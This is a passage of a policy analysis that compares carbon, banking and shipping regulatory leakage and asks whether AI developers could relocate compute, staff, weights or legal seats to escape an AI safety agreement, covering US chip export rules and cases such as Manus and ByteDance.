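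Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, found no evidence that the EU's emissions trading system had moved manufacturing abroad. They looked at the value and carbon content of traded goods, and an earlier version of the paper describes four measures of how strict the system was for each industry. In preliminary results, they put the cost of the carbon in a product at between 0.1 and 50 percent of its price. If carbon costs had driven customers abroad, imports should have grown faster in the industries with the highest costs, but they didn't. The study's main limit is that its trade data cover only 2004, 2007 and 2011, so it could easily have missed a slow change.

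The system also gave free allowances to protect the industries most likely to leave. Suppose a steelworks emits a million tonnes a year and gets 900,000 allowances free, and each allowance costs €20. It pays €2 million a year instead of €20 million. If it closed, it would normally lose free allowances worth €18 million a year, so it has a good reason to stay open. The protection against foreign competitors is weaker. Each extra tonne the steelworks emits still costs it €20, because it uses up an allowance it could have sold, so it may raise its prices and lose some customers.

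Governments gave out free allowances generously. According to CE Delft (2021), a research firm, an industry could qualify for them because of its added carbon costs, its exposure to foreign trade, or both. By the end of 2009 it was clear that 60 percent of industrial sectors, representing 95 percent of emissions, would qualify. Allowances were also cheap for years, at about €3 in 2013. AMO, a Czech research organization, says low to moderate prices and free allowances are the widely accepted explanation for why studies found so little leakage between 2005 and 2020.

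The role of free allowances is less certain than that explanation suggests. Kuusi and Wang (2022), in *Trade Flows, Carbon Leakage, and the EU Emissions Trading System*, describe a working paper by Ulmer that compared sectors that narrowly qualified for free allowances with sectors that had to buy theirs. Free allowances made little difference to how much those sectors traded. The comparison may not apply to the sectors most exposed to leakage, which were far from the cut-off.

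The protection may have slowed cuts in emissions. Industrial emissions fell by less than 9 percent between 2013 and 2022, compared with nearly 30 percent in the energy sector, where the rules were stricter, according to Bruegel, an economic research organization in Brussels. But power companies also had advantages, such as cheaper wind turbines and few foreign competitors. Still, finding no leakage under a mild rule doesn't prove that a stricter one would cause none.

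Later research has found some leakage. Kuusi and Wang used trade data for 60 countries from 2000 to 2018, which includes years when more companies had to buy their allowances. They estimate that the EU's emissions trading system raised the carbon intensity of EU imports by 4 percent. In the version published two years later, Wang and Kuusi (2024) again find some leakage, which they conclude moderately increased the total carbon in the EU's trade.

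Studies of investment mostly find small effects. According to Kuusi and Wang, *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) used data from 2007 to 2014 on where multinationals emitted carbon and found no significant shift out of the EU. A study of German multinationals up to 2013 found that only a few had moved production, none of them energy-intensive. Its co-author Nicolas Koch told Clean Energy Wire that the result was plausible because plants in energy-intensive industries are expensive to replace. A study of Italian manufacturers found a weak effect on the number of new foreign sites but a larger one on production at foreign subsidiaries.

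Conditions have changed since most of these studies. Allowances averaged about €80 in 2022 and 2023 and €65 in 2024, according to the European Commission. This year the EU began replacing free allowances with a charge on carbon-intensive imports. Germany's environment agency warns that the charge won't help European companies that export to countries with lower carbon prices (Umweltbundesamt, 2026).

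### Why forecasts run higher

*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed both forecasts and measurements. Forecast leakage rates in 25 modelling studies ranged from −8 to 90 percent and averaged 27 percent. The measurements were less consistent. Some showed that American states with a carbon market imported more electricity from states without one, and that companies moved investment away from the carbon markets in the EU and several Chinese regions. Findings on trade in goods were mixed.

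Part of the difference is that the models often simulate a stricter policy than companies have faced. They also usually include an effect that trade studies can hardly detect. When Europe burns less coal and gas, world prices fall and other countries burn more. The price change affects all countries at once, so comparing imports from one country with imports from another won't reveal it. The models also show the economy after companies have fully adjusted, which for a steel industry could take decades. Their results depend heavily on their assumptions. Aichele and Felbermayr cite one forecast of 130 percent for Kyoto, while most of the others they list are between 5 and 40 percent.

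Forecasts are still useful for comparing designs. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, the forecast leakage rate falls by about 4.7 percentage points for each additional 10 percent of world emissions a scheme covers. They cite a model in which leakage through lost competitiveness falls from 28 to 3 percent if China joins the EU's efforts. For an agreement that starts with a few states, adding the largest competitor may therefore reduce leakage more than any adjustment to the rules.

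Forecast leakage rates don't rise with the carbon price. The leakage rate is the increase in emissions abroad divided by the cut at home. A higher price can increase emissions abroad, but it also cuts more emissions at home, so the rate doesn't have to rise.

### Loans through foreign branches

British bank regulation is a rare case where researchers could estimate the whole leakage rate. A capital requirement sets how much of a bank's funding must come from its shareholders, and this funding usually costs the bank more than borrowing. From 1998 to 2007, the British regulator set a separate requirement for each bank and changed it from time to time. The requirements ranged from 8 to 23 percent of a bank's risk-adjusted assets.

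The regulator had no such power over branches of foreign banks. A foreign bank's subsidiary in London is a separate company, so it had to follow British requirements, but a branch is part of the foreign bank and followed the rules of the bank's home country, which typically required only 8 percent. Subsidiaries and branches could compete for the same borrowers.

Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, studied 104 regulated banks and 173 foreign branches. When a bank's requirement rose by a tenth, for example from 10 to 11 percent, its lending fell by roughly 7 percent. For every 1 percent that regulated banks cut from their lending growth, foreign branches added 3 percent to theirs. The branches were much smaller, with average lending of £0.63 billion against £9.5 billion for a regulated bank, so the leakage rate was

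3.0 × (0.63 ÷ 9.5) × (173 ÷ 104) ≈ 0.33

About a third of the reduction in lending therefore came back through the branches.

This evidence is stronger than that from the trade studies because the regulator mostly changed requirements for reasons unrelated to demand for loans, such as weaknesses in a bank's organization and reporting. The researchers also checked whether bad loans explained the changes and found that they didn't. But the estimate leaves out loans made directly from abroad and money that companies raised by selling bonds, so total leakage was probably higher. The estimate also comes from one country with an unusually large number of foreign banks.

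Most of the leakage probably stayed in Britain because lenders need to know their borrowers. A branch in Britain could judge a builder in Leeds much more easily than a bank in Frankfurt could. In early results from a follow-up study, banking groups with both a subsidiary and a branch in Britain moved loans from one to the other, which let them keep the customers. These shifts were larger than the leakage between unrelated banks.

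Money also moves between countries, though nobody has estimated a similar rate for it. *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2011) found strong evidence that banks transferred funds to countries with fewer regulations. It used data on claims by banks in 26 countries on borrowers in 120 countries. Those claims grew from $1.3 trillion in 1990 to almost $34 trillion in 2007. The effect was much stronger where the receiving country was rich and protected property and creditors well, because banks also wanted courts that would help them recover their money.

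These flows don't show how much lending escaped regulation, because a bank's home regulator may still count foreign loans made by its head office. A subsidiary abroad is more likely to follow local rules. Moving abroad can also spread good practice. In *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, Taboada (2015) describes research with Andrew Karolyi which found that banks buying foreign banks tended to come from countries with stricter regulation than their targets' countries. Investors reacted more favourably to such deals. Karolyi and Taboada thought this fitted a fairly harmless form of regulatory arbitrage better than a destructive one.

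### Ships that change flag

A ship has the nationality of the country that registers it, and that country's law governs much of what happens on board. In 1922 the American owner of two passenger liners, the *Reliance* and the *Resolute*, moved them to Panama's register so that they could serve alcohol during Prohibition. Other owners followed to save on taxes and wages.

UN figures show that more than 70 percent of the world's cargo capacity now sails under a flag other than that of the owner's country, up from about 40 percent in 1989. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register around 45 percent of the world's capacity, although local companies own very few of these ships. A Greek owner can register a tanker in Liberia while still managing it from Piraeus and sending it to the same ports as before.

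The effect on safety was bad at first. Two Liberian-registered tankers caused enormous oil spills, the *Torrey Canyon* off Cornwall in 1967 and the *Amoco Cadiz* off Brittany in 1978. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have since joined the main safety conventions, and their ships generally do well in European port inspections. Owners who want less scrutiny can still find it on smaller registers. Many European owners have switched a ship's flag just before its last voyage to a South Asian scrapping beach, because the EU's ship recycling rules apply to EU-flagged ships.

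Wages and taxes did not recover in the same way. Norway lost much of its fleet to foreign registers in the 1980s, and in 1987 it opened a second register that let owners hire foreign crews at foreign wages. Denmark and Germany soon did something similar. Ships came back, but only because these countries had relaxed their strict rules. A leakage rate would not capture this, because it measures only the activity that leaves under a fixed set of rules.

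### What made activity move

A company gains from moving if

(s − l) × T > M

where s is what it saves each year by escaping the rule, l is the yearly profit it loses by serving its customers from outside, T is the number of years it expects the difference in rules to last, and M is the cost of moving. The formula ignores interest.

If the steelworks in the earlier example had to spend €1 billion on a new plant abroad to save €2 million a year, it would take 500 years to recover the cost. Without free allowances, at €70 a tonne, it would save €70 million a year and recover the cost in about 14 years. A shipowner who pays $50,000 to change flags and saves $500,000 a year recovers the cost in about five weeks.

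| | European heavy industry, 2005–2012 | British bank lending, 1998–2007 | Ship registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the rule relative to revenue | Low for most firms, because most allowances were free | Moderate, and higher for banks with strict requirements | High where taxes and wages were high |
| Cost of moving | A new plant | A loan from a different lender | A fee and some paperwork |
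| Serving the old market from outside | Possible, but with freight costs | Easy, since the branches were already in Britain | Easy on international routes |
| How long the difference would last | Uncertain | Uncertain, but a loan is quick to move | Decades |
| What moved | Little or nothing that early studies could detect | About a third of the lending that banks cut | More than 70 percent of cargo capacity, on paper |

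Three cases are too few to show how much each factor matters, and the last row compares quite different things, but there is some evidence within the cases. The United States reserves shipping between its own ports for American-flagged ships, and owners in that trade have kept the American flag despite its high costs. They can't serve the same customers under any other flag, so l is very large.

The formula also explains why new investment may go abroad even when existing plants stay. A company that needs a new factory has to build it somewhere, so M is only the difference in building costs between the two countries. If the company already has a half-empty factory abroad, M is close to zero. This fits the Italian study, in which production at foreign subsidiaries responded more than the number of new sites did.

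### When a little leakage is enough

A leakage rate of 10 percent would be a success for a climate treaty, because 90 percent of the emissions cut would remain, but it could be a failure where a single careless actor can do the harm. The *Amoco Cadiz* oil spill in Brittany came from one Liberian-registered tanker, and it would have been just as bad if every other tanker on that register had been safe.

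Suppose an AI agreement covers five developers that each have a 0.5 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The agreement cuts their total training compute by 100 units and lowers each developer's chance to 0.1 percent, so their combined annual risk falls by about 2 percentage points. Corvane, a developer outside the agreement, gains 10 units, enough to train its first model capable of catastrophic harm. Because Corvane is careless, its annual chance of causing a catastrophe rises from zero to 1.5 percent. The leakage rate is 10 percent measured in compute and 75 percent measured in risk.

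If 50 small developers had shared the same 10 units, perhaps none of them could have trained a dangerous model. To judge whether leakage is dangerous, a government therefore has to know how much activity moved, who gained it, and what they can now do with it.

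## Whether AI developers could move to escape an agreement

Losing a developer already at the frontier would damage an agreement most, because that developer could resume training elsewhere with everything it has learned. It would also have the most to move. Its chips, staff, models, money, legal headquarters and customers differ greatly in how easily they can cross a border, and a government that can stop one of these from leaving may have little power over another.

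### What would have to move

| Part of the developer | How easily it moves | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Slowly if the developer moves its own; quickly if it rents chips already running abroad | Governments that control chip exports, and chip makers |
| Staff | One person within weeks; thousands only in full view | The home government if it restricts travel, and the new country through visas |
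| Model weights (the parameters) | Within minutes, as files | The home government, if the law forbids it and someone notices |
| Money | Within days, if banks cooperate | The home government, and the United States through its hold over banks |
| Legal seat | Within weeks or months, mostly by paperwork | Investment regulators and tax offices |
| Customers | They stay where they are | The government of each market |

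Halden AI, the large invented developer in Norland, might not need to move all six. If Norland's law applied only to training on its own territory, Halden could avoid it by renting a data centre in Estmark. To escape Norland's government altogether, Halden would have to move nearly everything abroad, because Norland could still put pressure on it through any staff, bank accounts or sales that remained.

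The parts are also less useful separately. The largest open models are about a terabyte, which takes less than 15 minutes to send over a ten-gigabit connection. Whoever receives the files can run the model straight away, but needs chips and experienced staff to train a better one. A company that took only its weights would soon fall behind its competitors. But if its model is dangerous, it stays just as dangerous after better ones come out.

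To escape an agreement, a frontier developer would also need to move to a non-party state that has plenty of electricity and capital and can resist pressure from the founding group. If the United States and China were both founders, few states would qualify, because most states with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with one or both.

### Why a frontier company probably can't leave the United States

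*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that the American president could easily stop a frontier developer from leaving, and probably would. It considers a company that wants to escape American power completely. Such a company couldn't keep renting chips from Microsoft or Amazon, because the government could give orders to them instead.

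The president could use two existing powers to restrict a company's move abroad without asking Congress. The first is export control under the Export Administration Regulations, which cover AI chips. Taking controlled chips out of the country counts as an export even if the company doesn't sell them. The second is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad by freezing assets and blocking transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. A company could hardly move without a foreign landlord, bank or supplier, so the act would apply even if all its chips stayed behind. Executives who broke either law could go to prison.

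A frontier developer also could not leave secretly. It would need to move millions of AI chips, while smugglers often move them in batches of a few thousand. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know about the plan. Cloud companies, shippers and banks that helped would be breaking the law too.

If the company abandoned its American assets and started again abroad, it would probably have to replace its chips. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all of their AI data centres in the United States, according to Redwood Research, although it found no good figures on where each frontier company does its computing. The company would have to buy new chips from manufacturers that need American equipment and software, and the US government could threaten to cut those manufacturers off. Nearly every large international bank does business in the United States and would have to refuse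 the company as a customer. If the company secretly took its model weights abroad, it would be exposed when a very capable model appeared there without the long training run that normally produces one.

Redwood Research also expects there to be political will to stop developers from leaving, since leaders of both parties treat the American lead in AI as a matter of national security. Developers might not escape by moving to an allied country either. The United States has threatened allies to make them enforce its chip controls against China, and has used sanctions to force European companies to comply with its policy on Iran.

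The argument is convincing about chips and money but less certain about the law. None of the cited precedents involves an American company trying to move abroad. Courts have ruled against President Trump's use of the emergency act for tariffs, but Redwood thinks that ruling wouldn't help a departing company, because tariffs are taxes and not outright prohibitions. However, the act exempts "information or informational materials", and this exemption helped TikTok win a court order against Trump's first attempt to ban it in 2020. A company could argue that model weights are also information. The president might then have to rely on export controls, which would first need a rule that covers weights.

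### Moving without leaving

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports. Redwood's statement that moving a company's intellectual property would be illegal therefore seems to depend on the president acting first, and he could not recall files that a company had already sent abroad.

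It is also hard to stop people from leaving. Redwood accepts that American researchers could probably leave with their own savings, but doubts that they would remember enough to compete with the companies they left.

A company could also move gradually by installing its new chips abroad. Suppose Halden's computing power doubles every year and it installs all the new chips in Estmark. After one year half of its chips would be there, after two years three-quarters, and after three years seven-eighths. Halden could do this without moving its headquarters or any existing chips out of Norland. If the agreement later became stricter, Halden would have much less left to move.

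Companies have ordinary reasons to expand like this. More than 40 AI companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, opened or announced offices in Singapore in 2026, according to The Business Times' *Singapore courts AI firms in edge over its rival Hong Kong*. Almost half of them are American. Mistral, which opened its office in November, plans to double its headcount to about 200 and do research there. None of this is evidence that companies are moving to escape an agreement, and a sales office adds little to a company's ability to train models. But a regulator would struggle to tell when normal expansion had become relocation.

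Redwood Research expects that the government would resist even a gradual move. There is some precedent for this. The Biden administration's rule would have made companies keep at least half their computing power in the United States, and in November Trump threatened to penalize American companies that build data centres abroad. But an American rule on remote computing from the same month is more permissive towards these companies. It requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, but exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

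All these powers depend on a president who wants to use them. Redwood's president wants to protect America's lead in AI, which isn't the same as wanting to enforce a safety agreement. A new president might dislike a treaty his predecessor signed and see it as the threat to that lead. He may then be happy to let an American company train its next model in Estmark, as long as Americans still own it, which would be much quieter than withdrawing from the treaty.

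The argument also applies only to a country with as much control over chips and banking as the United States has. If Canada and the Netherlands started an agreement without the United States, a Canadian developer could move to California, where it would find more capital and chips, and a government with no reason to make it return.

### Who has moved and who has only threatened to

The known cases include real moves as well as threats, and companies had different reasons for them.

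| Case | Act or threat | Rule behind it | What moved | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba and ByteDance train models in South-East Asia, 2025 | Act | American export controls | Computing | The United States restricted such rentals in November 2026 |
| Manus becomes a Singapore company, 2025 | Act | American investment rules | Legal seat and some of the work | China undid its sale to Meta, but it remained in Singapore |
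| OpenAI says it might leave the EU, 2023 | Threat | Safety and transparency duties | Nothing | OpenAI withdrew the remark two days later |
| OpenAI warns that talent will leave California, 2024 | Threat | Safety duties | Nothing | The governor vetoed the bill |
| OpenAI executives reportedly discuss leaving California, 2025 | Reported discussion | Charity law | Nothing | OpenAI stayed |

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. From October 2023 it also barred sales in other countries to companies headquartered in China, but those companies could apparently still rent the chips. According to WilmerHale, the Commerce Department had earlier advised that supplying computing power was a service, not an export. As sales to China fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, according to The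 National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

By November 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres, according to The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). This offshore training had grown steadily since April, when the United States moved to restrict the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. A data centre operator in Singapore called it "all legally compliant", in a passage of the report reproduced by OODA Loop.

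w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* describes ByteDance's plan to use the chips through a company called Aolani. A B200 can do about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at 40 percent of full speed all 36,000 together could reach 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold, in about five weeks. But Aolani was then operating only about $100 million worth of hardware, 4 percent of what the plan required, so even a wealthy developer may have to wait for its provider to buy the chips.

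ByteDance moved only its computing abroad. It could bring a finished model home and run it on Chinese-made chips, and it had good reason to stay in China, where it earned three-quarters of its revenue. The case suggests that a rule covering only training on a state's own territory would be easy to avoid while developers can rent chips in countries outside the agreement.

Manus moved its legal seat instead. Its software agents, which browse the web and write reports for users, relied largely on other companies' models, so it had no large cluster of chips to move. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025, Butterfly Effect turned Manus into a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). It wanted to get around American limits on investment in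 Chinese AI, as Hindustan Times' *China's AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country* explains. The move succeeded at first, and in December Meta agreed to buy Manus for $2 billion.

The Chinese government then used the leverage it still had. In March 2026 it summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing and barred them from leaving the country, according to a Financial Times report cited in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). On 27 April China's planning agency prohibited the purchase and told the companies to withdraw it (Crellin, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, 2026). Manus announced in September that it was independent again.

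China stopped the sale of Manus and gained some influence over its plans, but the company did not have to return to China. In October it raised more than $500 million from investors including the Chinese company Tencent, according to Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars*. It was still based in Singapore, where its two founders had appeared at a product launch the month before, and it was hiring teams to build products for the Chinese market.

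In May 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote that it had no plans to leave. OpenAI opened an office in Dublin and in 2025 signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI was already an American company, so leaving the EU would have meant giving up customers there but not moving any of its research.

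The warning about California concerned SB 1047. In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author that it could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The governor vetoed the bill, so we can't know whether they would have left. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters in San Francisco since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but that law requires much less of them than SB 1047 would have. The third OpenAI case concerned the company's restructuring from a nonprofit, not AI safety. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the restructuring. OpenAI denied any plan to leave, and the state's attorney general allowed a revised version the next month.

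The companies that moved were responding to export and investment rules, while those facing safety duties only talked about moving. The simplest explanation is that the companies facing safety duties had less at stake. Alibaba would struggle to train a competitive model without advanced chips, whereas OpenAI can publish a safety framework and carry on. An agreement limited to tests and reports would therefore give companies little reason to leave. A ban on large training runs would put them in a position more like Alibaba's, so their response to safety duties is not a reliable guide to what they would do under a ban. The evidence is also limited to five cases, which leave out any company that quietly put a new research team abroad.

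### Small developers and announced deadlines

Most of the obstacles that keep a frontier company from moving don't apply to Pipit Labs, the small invented developer with forty employees and rented computers. Two thousand H100 chips could repeat Pipit's largest training run in about a month, so it could move by renting from a different data centre, without building one. Its departure wouldn't be major news, and a president is unlikely to declare an emergency over it. But renting also makes Pipit vulnerable, because a government that can't find Pipit may still be able to tell the data centre to stop serving it.

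A phase-in also gives Pipit time to leave while it is still small. Suppose Norland announces that companies of Pipit's type will face duties costing $5 million a year, starting in four years, and Pipit expects Estmark to stay outside the agreement for four years after that. Moving to Estmark would save Pipit $20 million, before the cost of the move. If moving costs $50,000 per employee, Pipit can move its 40 employees now for $2 million. If its staff doubles every year, it will have 640 employees when the duties begin, and moving will cost $32 million. Pipit would therefore leave now if it left at all. It would have stayed if it had learned of the duties only when they began.

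This probably overstates the danger, because most small companies never become large. If Pipit has a one in ten chance of growing enough to be covered, its expected saving is $2 million, which only pays for the move. It might also lose customers or investors by leaving. Making the duties less expensive would also reduce the incentive to move. If they cost $500,000 a year at first, for a registration form and a few basic tests, even a company certain to be covered would save just $2 million over the four years.

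Governments also cannot solve the problem by keeping the timetable secret, because legislatures have to debate a treaty before they ratify it. A sudden extension would also leave small developers no time to prepare. Norland would do better to avoid a large jump in duties at the threshold.

There is little evidence yet on how small AI developers react to an announced safety deadline. The nearest comparison is China, where founders can see that the government will restrict them if they succeed. *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion* (Lim and Loo, 2026) reports that after the Manus case, China introduced outbound investment rules on 1 July 2026 that affected companies using Singapore as a gateway. China also banned the export of frontier models and source code and told AI companies to seek permission before raising Western money, according to the Hindustan Times article.

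Some prominent companies responded by moving their holding companies from places such as the Cayman Islands to mainland China, presumably to win approval to list on a stock market there. Many smaller ones moved away from China instead. Some founders now arrive in Singapore with little more than an idea, giving up Chinese grants and subsidies to build their company outside China. This fits the example of Pipit, since leaving is easiest before the founders have built a company.

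But the founders mainly want American capital. One small company in Singapore, which makes software that reads text in images, believes investors would value it at 10 to 15 times as much in America as in China. If the states in an AI agreement had the best access to capital, the same motive would keep small developers in those states. Contractors in Chengdu, in south-western China, still do most of the Singapore company's engineering, so a regulator that looked only at where companies register would think it had left China when most of its engineering had not.

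### Researchers who leave for outside states

A developer that stays where it is can still lose researchers to countries outside the agreement. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which drafted the proposed treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, worries that so few researchers can advance frontier AI that projects in those countries could gain a great deal if even a few moved there. A party might also secretly place its own research in a state that inspectors can't visit. If the other parties suspected this, they would have less reason to keep their promises.

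MIRI and Redwood Research seem to disagree here because they are answering different questions. Redwood asks whether people who left could keep up with the leading American companies, and thinks the knowledge in their heads would not be enough. MIRI asks whether they could help an outsider build something dangerous, which might take less. For example, A. Q. Khan didn't need to match the European centrifuge industry to give Pakistan a bomb.

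Chips still limit what a researcher can do abroad. The MIRI team's plan would deny states outside the agreement both AI chips and the machines that make them. The team expects that researchers in a state with little computing power would need many years to find methods efficient enough to overcome the shortage. That estimate depends on forecasts of training efficiency, which vary enormously, and on the agreement's founders controlling nearly all the chips. Many chips can accumulate elsewhere before a government decides to act, as South-East Asia's data centres show.

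China has gone furthest in restricting people's movement. It requires some AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get permission before they travel abroad, according to the Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. Since 15 September 2026, its exit rules have also allowed officials to stop citizens from leaving where industrial or technological security is at risk, according to IANS's *China's new 'digital iron curtain'* (2026). Democracies would find such limits much harder to justify. The limits may also backfire. Several new arrivals in Singapore told reporters for the Hindustan Times article that they won't go back because of reports that the limits now extend to researchers' relatives.

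Barriers to movement may also stop the wrong people. In ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, an analyst at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, says elite researchers and founders may still have the money and contacts to cross borders, while students and mid-career engineers are more likely to get stuck. That would be close to the worst result for an AI agreement, because the few people whose knowledge matters most would remain the most mobile.

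The MIRI team would make it a crime for researchers to continue banned work abroad, but it would also pay former AI developers to do safer research at home. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, the European Union and Japan similarly helped fund a centre in Moscow that paid tens of thousands of former weapons scientists to do civilian work. AI researchers would cost far more. Paying 2,000 of them $1 million each would cost $2 billion a year, somewhat less than the value of the chips ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia. Some would still leave for a higher offer or because they thought the ban was wrong, but the payments would make each of them more expensive for an outside state to hire.

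## Rules that follow a developer across borders

Norland may be unable to stop Halden AI from moving to Estmark, but it can write rules that still apply after the move. It can base them on who owns the company, who buys its models or where its chips come from. Governments have done this with banks, ships, chemicals and, since November 2026, rented AI chips.

### When a government extends its reach

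Most laws apply only inside a country's borders. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, explain why with a three-step game. A government first regulates activity on its own territory, where it has police and good information. Companies then comply, leave the market, or evade the rule by moving the regulated activity abroad while still selling to the same customers. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to what companies do abroad.

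Evasion is easiest for digital products. Google scanned the books for Google Books in the United States, where it could rely on copyright law's fair-use defence, and also offered the service in Europe. According to Lancieri and colleagues, Google arguably avoided liability in the EU because the scanning happened elsewhere. A developer that trained a model in Estmark and sold access to it in Norland would be doing much the same.

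Governments sometimes respond by extending the law beyond their borders. After a court ruled that Microsoft didn't have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018. American companies must now hand over data under a warrant wherever they keep it. A wider law reduces s, the yearly saving in the earlier formula for when a company gains from moving, (s − l) × T > M. If Norland's duties apply to every model sold in Norland, Halden saves nothing by moving unless it also gives up its customers there.

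Such laws are still the exception, partly because several governments may extend conflicting rules to the same company, which then has to make a different product for each market. A country that attracts companies with light rules also gains more reason to cater to those companies once they arrive, as Lancieri and colleagues illustrate with Ireland and its technology companies. They doubt that the United States or the EU could impose its AI rules on everyone else, since other countries have too much at stake. They expect fragmentation with occasional bursts of cooperation.

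### Ownership and the American chip rule

The United States barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, and the companies rented them in South-East Asia. A new rule on renting took effect on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced it and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the centre will give certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The rule covers companies with headquarters in China, Macau and other places under American arms embargoes.

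For each chip, the measure is

total processing performance = peak speed in trillions of operations a second × bits per operation

An H100 can do about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it 15,832 units. By The National Law Review's calculation, 758 of these chips exceed the threshold. At 40 percent of full speed, they would take about five months to train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A company just below the threshold could therefore train a fairly large model, but not one at the frontier.

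The rule depends on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a Malaysian subsidiary. To catch restructurings and spin-offs, BIS also requires suppliers to find out whether data centres have checked who owns or controls their customers. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also applies when a customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a restricted company.

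If several buildings share work as one system, the rule counts them together as "linked data centres", even if their only connection is digital. A company that rented 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators would have to link them to use them all for one training run. Morrison Foerster also explains that if an operator starts serving restricted companies above the threshold after the chips are delivered, the change counts as a new transfer that needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

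The rule separately requires a licence for chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to this list, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could restrict imports from them. The National Law Review concludes that the rule's text doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting chips in data centres inside the United States, because those chips haven't been exported.

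Courts may find that the rule exceeds BIS's powers. The government had held for nearly twenty years that renting out computing power isn't an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would give BIS explicit power over remote access. The House passed it on 12 January 2026, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* notes, but it hasn't become law. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported resistance from industry groups and from foreign governments wary of such broad power over a cross-border service. WilmerHale points out that BIS had lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. BIS now says that a 2023 rule already covered data centres whose main users were restricted companies, a claim Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

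The American chip rule is an export control that does not depend on how safely a developer works. It limits careful and careless Chinese developers equally, and does not limit American developers at all. The United States can also relax its controls on its own. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the agency would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China and Macau, and introduced case-by-case review.

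A safety agreement could use the ultimate-parent test to apply each party's duties to any developer whose ultimate parent is on that party's territory, wherever the developer trains. Halden, whose parent is in Norland, would then have the same duties in a rented Estmark data centre as at home. Corvane, whose parent is in Estmark, would have none. Norland's inspectors have no right to enter a building in Estmark, so Norland would depend on Halden's records or the data centre's cooperation to check compliance.

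### Access to a large market

The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if it has no office there. A foreign developer must normally appoint a representative in the EU first. The European Commission can demand documents, fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn. Corvane would have duties under such a law as soon as it sold its model in the EU, and Halden could not avoid those duties by moving.

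Josephson, in *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence*, lists five conditions, taken from the legal scholar Anu Bradford, for a rule in one market to change what a company does elsewhere. The market must be large compared with the alternatives. Its government must want a strict rule and be able to enforce it. Companies must be unable to escape the rule by moving the regulated activity. Finally, making one product for everyone must be cheaper than making a separate version for the strict market.

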